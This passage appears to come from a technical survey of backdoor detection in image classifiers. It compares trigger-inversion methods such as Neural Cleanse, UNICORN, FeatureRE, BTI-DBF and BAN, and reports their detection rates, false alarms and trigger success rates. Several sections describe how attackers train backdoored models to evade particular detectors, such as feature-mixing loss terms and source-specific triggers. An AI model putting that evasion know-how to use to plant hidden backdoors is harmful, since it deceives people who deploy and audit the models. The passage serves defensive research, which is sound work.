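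These counts do not show whether Neural Cleanse flagged the right label. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten models for each attack and five runs per model. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse identified the right target in only 16% of runs, compared with 10% expected from guessing. On GTSRB and a 100-class part of ImageNet, the rates were 36% and 20%, far above the 2% and 1% expected from guessing. Some of the WaNet detections on CIFAR-10 may therefore have pointed to the wrong label, but the results on the other two datasets support the idea that some models have a small substitute for the warp.

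### Large triggers that fit the formula

The blended-noise results show that a large trigger is not always hard to detect. Xu, Liu and colleagues mixed 20% of a fixed random noise pattern into each triggered image. On CIFAR-10, this trigger has a mask norm of about 205. Neural Cleanse had missed white squares of about that size on GTSRB, yet it detected 59 of the 60 models with blended noise.

Xu, Huang and colleagues used a 10% noise trigger, which on their 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs has a norm of about 5,000, more than ten times that of a solid 20 × 20 square. Neural Cleanse still identified the right label in every run.

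The size of the attacker's trigger is therefore a poor guide to whether Neural Cleanse will find the backdoor. These models probably also react to noise in a small part of the image. Random noise has a distinctive value at every pixel, so a network may need only a few dozen pixels to recognize it. A blended picture can have large areas with little detail, which could explain why Neural Cleanse apparently did not repair the blended-picture backdoor on CIFAR-10.

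Neural Cleanse detected only 2 of 20 filter models. Filters change the whole image, but so does blended noise, so coverage cannot be the only reason it missed them. A filter changes colours and contrast in the same way everywhere, leaving no fixed local detail that a small mask could reproduce. Any small area of a filtered photo might look like part of an ordinary one.

### How well the recovered triggers work

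Wang, Mei and colleagues also measured how often each method's recovered trigger worked on test images not used in the search, again with ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. The attackers' own triggers worked on more than 95% of images.

| Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 89.47% | 99.61% |
| Blended pattern | 90.75% | 88.24% | 99.74% |
| Faint stripes | 89.69% | 91.32% | 99.17% |
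| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 65.28% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 63.54% | 94.57% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 72.93% | 97.50% |
| WaNet | 61.90% | 62.50% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.83% | 59.84% | 99.33% |

Neural Cleanse's figures can fall well below its 99% target because that target applies only to the images used in the search, which here numbered 100. A mask can fit peculiarities of those images and then fail on new ones. Tao and colleagues measured a similar gap in a clean CIFAR-10 model. They searched for triggers that change the model's prediction from one class to another, using 100 images and requiring a 90% success rate. On unseen test images, Neural Cleanse's triggers worked 65.52% of the time on average.

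A limit on mask size may also have lowered the rates. Without one, a mask that replaces the whole image with a picture of the target class would work on both old and new images. The FeatureRE paper describes inversion as a search with limits like this, for example that the trigger be smaller than a quarter of the image. If no mask within the limit reaches 99%, the search can end with one that works less often.

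The 61.90% for Neural Cleanse on WaNet is how often its trigger worked, not how much of the warp it recovered, and the trigger may not have used the backdoor at all. Triggers worked about as often on Tao and colleagues' clean model, which had no planted backdoor. The comparison is rough because their triggers only had to work on one class, but it suggests that a success rate of 60% to 70% on new images is weak evidence of a backdoor, whereas the 92.40% for patches is much stronger evidence.

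UNICORN classifies a model by this success rate instead of mask size. It reports a backdoor if the trigger recovered for any label works on more than 90% of images, so it does not need to compare labels. This can cause false alarms when a clean model has a natural trigger. The best natural patches in clean CIFAR-10 models had an average success rate close to the 90% threshold.

### The optimizer as a rival explanation

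Neural Cleanse could also miss a backdoor because its optimizer gets stuck before it reaches a small substitute trigger. Tao and colleagues argue that the blending formula makes this likely because it multiplies the mask by the pattern, and the optimizer has to adjust both together. If a pixel's mask value is 0.01, for example, changing its pattern colour by 100 brightness levels changes the image by only one level. This gives the optimizer little information about which colour would work there.

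Their method has no mask. Each colour value gets two adjustable amounts, p for brightening and n for darkening:

x′ = clip(x + p − n)

The clip function keeps the result within the valid colour range. The size penalty uses an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, so a pixel tends to settle at either no change or a large one. This discourages the many tiny changes that Neural Cleanse often leaves across an image.

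This formula also ignores neighbouring pixels, so it cannot copy a warp. Any trigger the method finds in a WaNet model must be a substitute for the warp.

Tao and colleagues downloaded the four published WaNet models and compared the anomaly indices from both searches with the usual threshold of 2.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
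| GTSRB | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The new search detected all four backdoors because it found much smaller triggers for the target labels. Tao and colleagues say the models had learned simple features such as curly lines, although the warp affects the whole picture. If the published models used noise mode, as in the standard attack, noise mode did not remove every small substitute trigger and may only have made the remaining ones too hard for Neural Cleanse to find.

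The CelebA result is especially surprising because Neural Cleanse's results had suggested that comparing labels by size could not work there. The target label did stand out with the new search, so the earlier search was at least part of the problem.

The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of the optimizer. It covers only one model per dataset, and the CIFAR-10 index is close to the threshold. The new method also changes the trigger formula and the measure of size, so the improvement may not come from better optimization alone.

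Xu, Huang and colleagues got much worse results with the same method. It identified the right target in 16% of runs on WaNet models for CIFAR-10, 28% for GTSRB and 14% for ImageNet, which is similar to or worse than Neural Cleanse. They trained new models instead of using the published ones, which may explain part of the difference. The version of the method may also matter. Tao and colleagues offer a faster, simplified version for clean models but found that backdoored models need the full one. The full version uses the S-shaped curve for the pixel changes as well as for the penalty.

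A better optimizer also finds smaller triggers for clean labels. In eight tests on normally trained ImageNet classifiers, Neural Cleanse changed about 26,500 pixels on average and Tao and colleagues' method changed about 580. Each test used one source class and one target class. The smaller triggers also worked more often, on 62% of new images compared with 42% for Neural Cleanse. Better optimization therefore makes a backdoor easier to detect only if the target label's trigger shrinks more than the other labels' triggers, as it apparently did in the four WaNet models.

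Patch backdoors can also look less suspicious if the search stops too early. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the target label's trigger was larger than those of many other labels until the fifth round of K-Arm's search, and became unusually small only later. However, when Tao and colleagues replaced K-Arm's optimizer with their own and tested it on 300 TrojAI models, accuracy rose by only two percentage points from nearly 90%.

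Poor optimization may therefore explain some of the missed WaNet backdoors, but it doesn't seem to explain the missed input-aware ones. Tao and colleagues' method identified the right target in only 16% of runs on input-aware models for CIFAR-10, compared with 100% on patches and blended noise in the same experiment.

### A more flexible trigger formula

UNICORN changes the formula so that it can express many more kinds of trigger. A neural network P first turns the image into another representation of the same picture. The method applies a mask and pattern there, and a second network Q turns the result back into an image:

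x′ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·t)

Neural Cleanse's formula is the special case in which P and Q leave the image unchanged. UNICORN trains both networks along with the mask and pattern during the search. It requires Q to undo P on ordinary images, so an image with no trigger comes back almost unchanged. The mask may cover at most about 10% of the new representation, and the triggered image must look similar to the original.

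A small change in the new representation can alter the whole image. In principle, the masked values could make Q bend or recolour each image differently. This removes the limits that prevent the blending formula from expressing a warp or a high-contrast filter.

But such a flexible formula can also express many changes that have nothing to do with the backdoor. UNICORN therefore also constrains the classifier's internal activations. It selects some of the activations at the last convolutional layer, about 10% by default, and takes their values from a triggered image and the rest from other, ordinary images. The classifier must still output the target label for this mixture. A backdoor should pass this test because its trigger works regardless of what the picture shows.

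Wang, Mei and colleagues tested the formula and the constraint separately. The table shows the success rates on new images of triggers recovered from CIFAR-10 models backdoored with the 1977 filter.

| Formula | Internal constraint | Network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern | No | ResNet-18 | 63.63% |
| Neural Cleanse's mask and pattern | Yes | ResNet-18 | 70.35% |
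| UNICORN's learned formula | No | EfficientNet-B0 | 63.20% |
| UNICORN's learned formula | Yes | EfficientNet-B0 | 92.42% |

Adding the internal constraint raised Neural Cleanse's detection accuracy on these models only from 52.5% to 55%. The learned formula without the constraint was no better, so UNICORN needed both the formula and the constraint. The networks differ between the first two rows and the last two, but UNICORN with the constraint also reached 96.54% on ResNet-18.

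The results are similar for the other triggers. Across eight kinds of trigger on EfficientNet-B0, the average success rate was 94.25% with the constraint and about 65% without it. Even on patches, which the simple formula can express, the rate fell from 98.95% to 68.08% without the constraint. With only 100 images, the flexible networks can apparently learn changes that work on those images but miss the backdoor.

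These results support the view that Neural Cleanse's formula is one cause of its failure on filters, because the constraint works well only with a formula that can express them. They also show that such a formula is not enough, because a search over a larger set of changes needs a criterion that favors the backdoor over all the other ways of reaching the target label. Neural Cleanse's criterion is small mask size, which suits patches but not filters.

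### A shared pattern inside the network

FeatureRE moves the mask and pattern from the image to the activations inside the classifier. If a stands for the activations of a clean image at the last convolutional layer, the search changes them as follows:

a′ = (1 − m)·a + m·t

This is the blending formula again, but the mask now selects internal features instead of pixels. The pattern t must also be something an image can produce, so FeatureRE trains a network to alter the images and calculates t as the average of the selected activations on the altered images. The alterations must be small, and the selected activations must be nearly the same for every altered image. By default, the mask covers at most 5% of the features.

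The method relies on a pattern found in six kinds of backdoor, including patches, filters, WaNet and the input-aware attack. In each, triggered images gave similar values on the neurons most closely connected with the backdoor, even when their pixel changes were very different. The researchers describe these values as lying on a plane in the space of activations. The trigger fixes the position in one direction, while the rest of the image can change it freely in the others.

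FeatureRE detected 19 of the 20 input-aware models, while K-Arm, which looks for a universal trigger in the pixels, detected two. This is evidence that input-aware triggers can still have a common effect inside the network, even after cross-trigger training. FeatureRE also detected nine of ten models with an all-to-all patch backdoor, because it searches every pair of source and target classes and reports any pair whose trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time.

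*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* reports an average accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE across all the main tests. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 86.5% when the search used the ninth convolutional layer to 94.75% when it used the last one. The paper attributes this to later layers separating trigger features from ordinary features more clearly. Accuracy fell considerably when the defender had fewer than ten images per class.

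An attacker who controls training can weaken this separation. The researchers trained patch models with an extra loss term that mixes the trigger's features with those of ordinary images. FeatureRE's accuracy was 65% on these models, compared with 98% on standard patch models. The extra term also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36% and the attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.67%. But a user without a clean model for comparison may not know that clean accuracy should be higher.

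Like noise mode and cross-trigger training, this attack exploits what a particular search relies on. A detector that searches inside the network can find backdoors that pixel searches miss, but an attacker can also train a backdoored model to evade it.

### Recovered triggers and real ones

Finding a trigger that works does not prove that a method has found the attacker's backdoor. Xu, Huang and colleagues examined this with FeatureRE and UNICORN. For the input-aware attack, they plotted the classifier's internal features in two dimensions. Images with recovered triggers lay far from those with the attacker's triggers, which suggests that the recovered triggers changed the prediction in a different way.

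Such plots can distort distances, so correctly identifying the target label is more convincing evidence. The table below shows how often each method did this on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF is Xu, Huang and colleagues' own method.

| Attacker's trigger | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended noise | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| WaNet | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 22% | 18% | 100% |
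| BppAttack | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE's 22% on the input-aware attack conflicts with its earlier detection of 19 of 20 such models. Some of the difference may come from how the tests were scored, since a method can correctly flag a model as backdoored but identify the wrong target label. The models and training settings also differed. UNICORN had similar trouble with WaNet on other datasets, identifying the right target in only 34% of runs on GTSRB and 28% on ImageNet.

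BTI-DBF starts with the features that the classifier needs for its ordinary task. It looks for a mask that separates these from the other internal features, so that the classifier should predict the correct labels from the first group and the wrong labels from the second. It then trains a network to alter images, within a limit on pixel changes, so that the first group changes as little as possible and the second as much as possible. It doesn't need to search every label.

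Separating features was essential to BTI-DBF, just as the internal constraint was to UNICORN. Without this separation, BTI-DBF identified the right target in 24% of runs on WaNet and 22% on the input-aware attack, instead of 100% on both. A network that can alter images freely is therefore not enough to identify the target reliably, even with a limit on the size of the changes.

Xu, Liu and colleagues found a flaw in BTI-DBF. It doesn't penalize the size of its feature mask, so it can satisfy its objective by putting nearly all the features into the ordinary group. The other group then gives wrong predictions because it is almost empty. In one patch model, the mask's sum was 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The original BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 patch models and none of the 20 models with blended noise. After they added a size penalty, it detected 18 of the patch models and all 20 of the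 blended-noise models.

They also compared this corrected version with the other methods, including their own, BAN, on the three network designs. The table shows how many of 60 models each method flagged.

| Method | Patch | Blended noise | WaNet | Input-aware | BppAttack | Clean (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
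| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 0 |

FeatureRE and UNICORN again found many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but they also flagged 17% and 33% of the clean models. This fits the earlier evidence that flexible formulas find many natural triggers in clean models. A fixed success-rate threshold does not always separate these from planted backdoors. Part of UNICORN's advantage on the input-aware attack may therefore come from its tendency to flag models whether or not they have a backdoor.

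Both methods also did worse than Neural Cleanse on patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the methods depend on backdoor features that differ strongly from ordinary ones, and that patches produce weaker features of this kind than WaNet or the input-aware attack. When the researchers separated a patch model's features with a limit on mask size, even the group that should have contained the backdoor predicted mostly correct labels. In the WaNet and input-aware models, that group predicted much less accurately.

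A trigger that is hard to describe in pixels may therefore be easier to find inside the network, while the opposite may hold for a patch. Reese and colleagues write in the final TrojAI report that searches in the input can struggle with complex triggers, and that searches in the network's internal representation can handle such triggers but may work less well across different architectures. For example, FeatureRE found 15 of 20 input-aware models built on ResNet-18 but only 8 of 20 built on VGG-16.

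Reese and colleagues also report that high trigger exclusivity is a problem for patches in object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one picture. Their search often recovered triggers that worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while patches in clean models could exceed 50%. Success rate alone could not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, even when the search considered the right kind of trigger, so the TrojAI team also checked how confident the model was about each object it detected.

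A source-specific backdoor can also defeat internal searches. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested SSDT, an attack whose triggers vary from image to image and work only on images from one class. Neural Cleanse, TABOR, FeatureRE and UNICORN missed all 20 models. The attack brings the features of triggered images close to those of ordinary ones, which leaves FeatureRE and UNICORN less of a difference to find. BAN and the corrected BTI-DBF detected all 20.

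BAN makes small changes to the classifier's weights instead of reconstructing a trigger. It chooses these changes to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. The errors spread over many labels in a clean model but tend to concentrate on the target label in a backdoored one, because the changes also activate neurons connected with the backdoor. BAN strengthens this effect with a feature mask similar to BTI-DBF's.

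This avoids needing a formula that can express the trigger, and BAN performed well on all five attacks in the table. Its disadvantage is that it doesn't produce a triggered image. Reese and colleagues consider a recovered trigger valuable because it gives direct evidence of a backdoor, whereas an analysis of the weights gives only a probability. That advantage is smaller for the input-aware attack, where FeatureRE and UNICORN can return triggers that work but do not resemble the attacker's.
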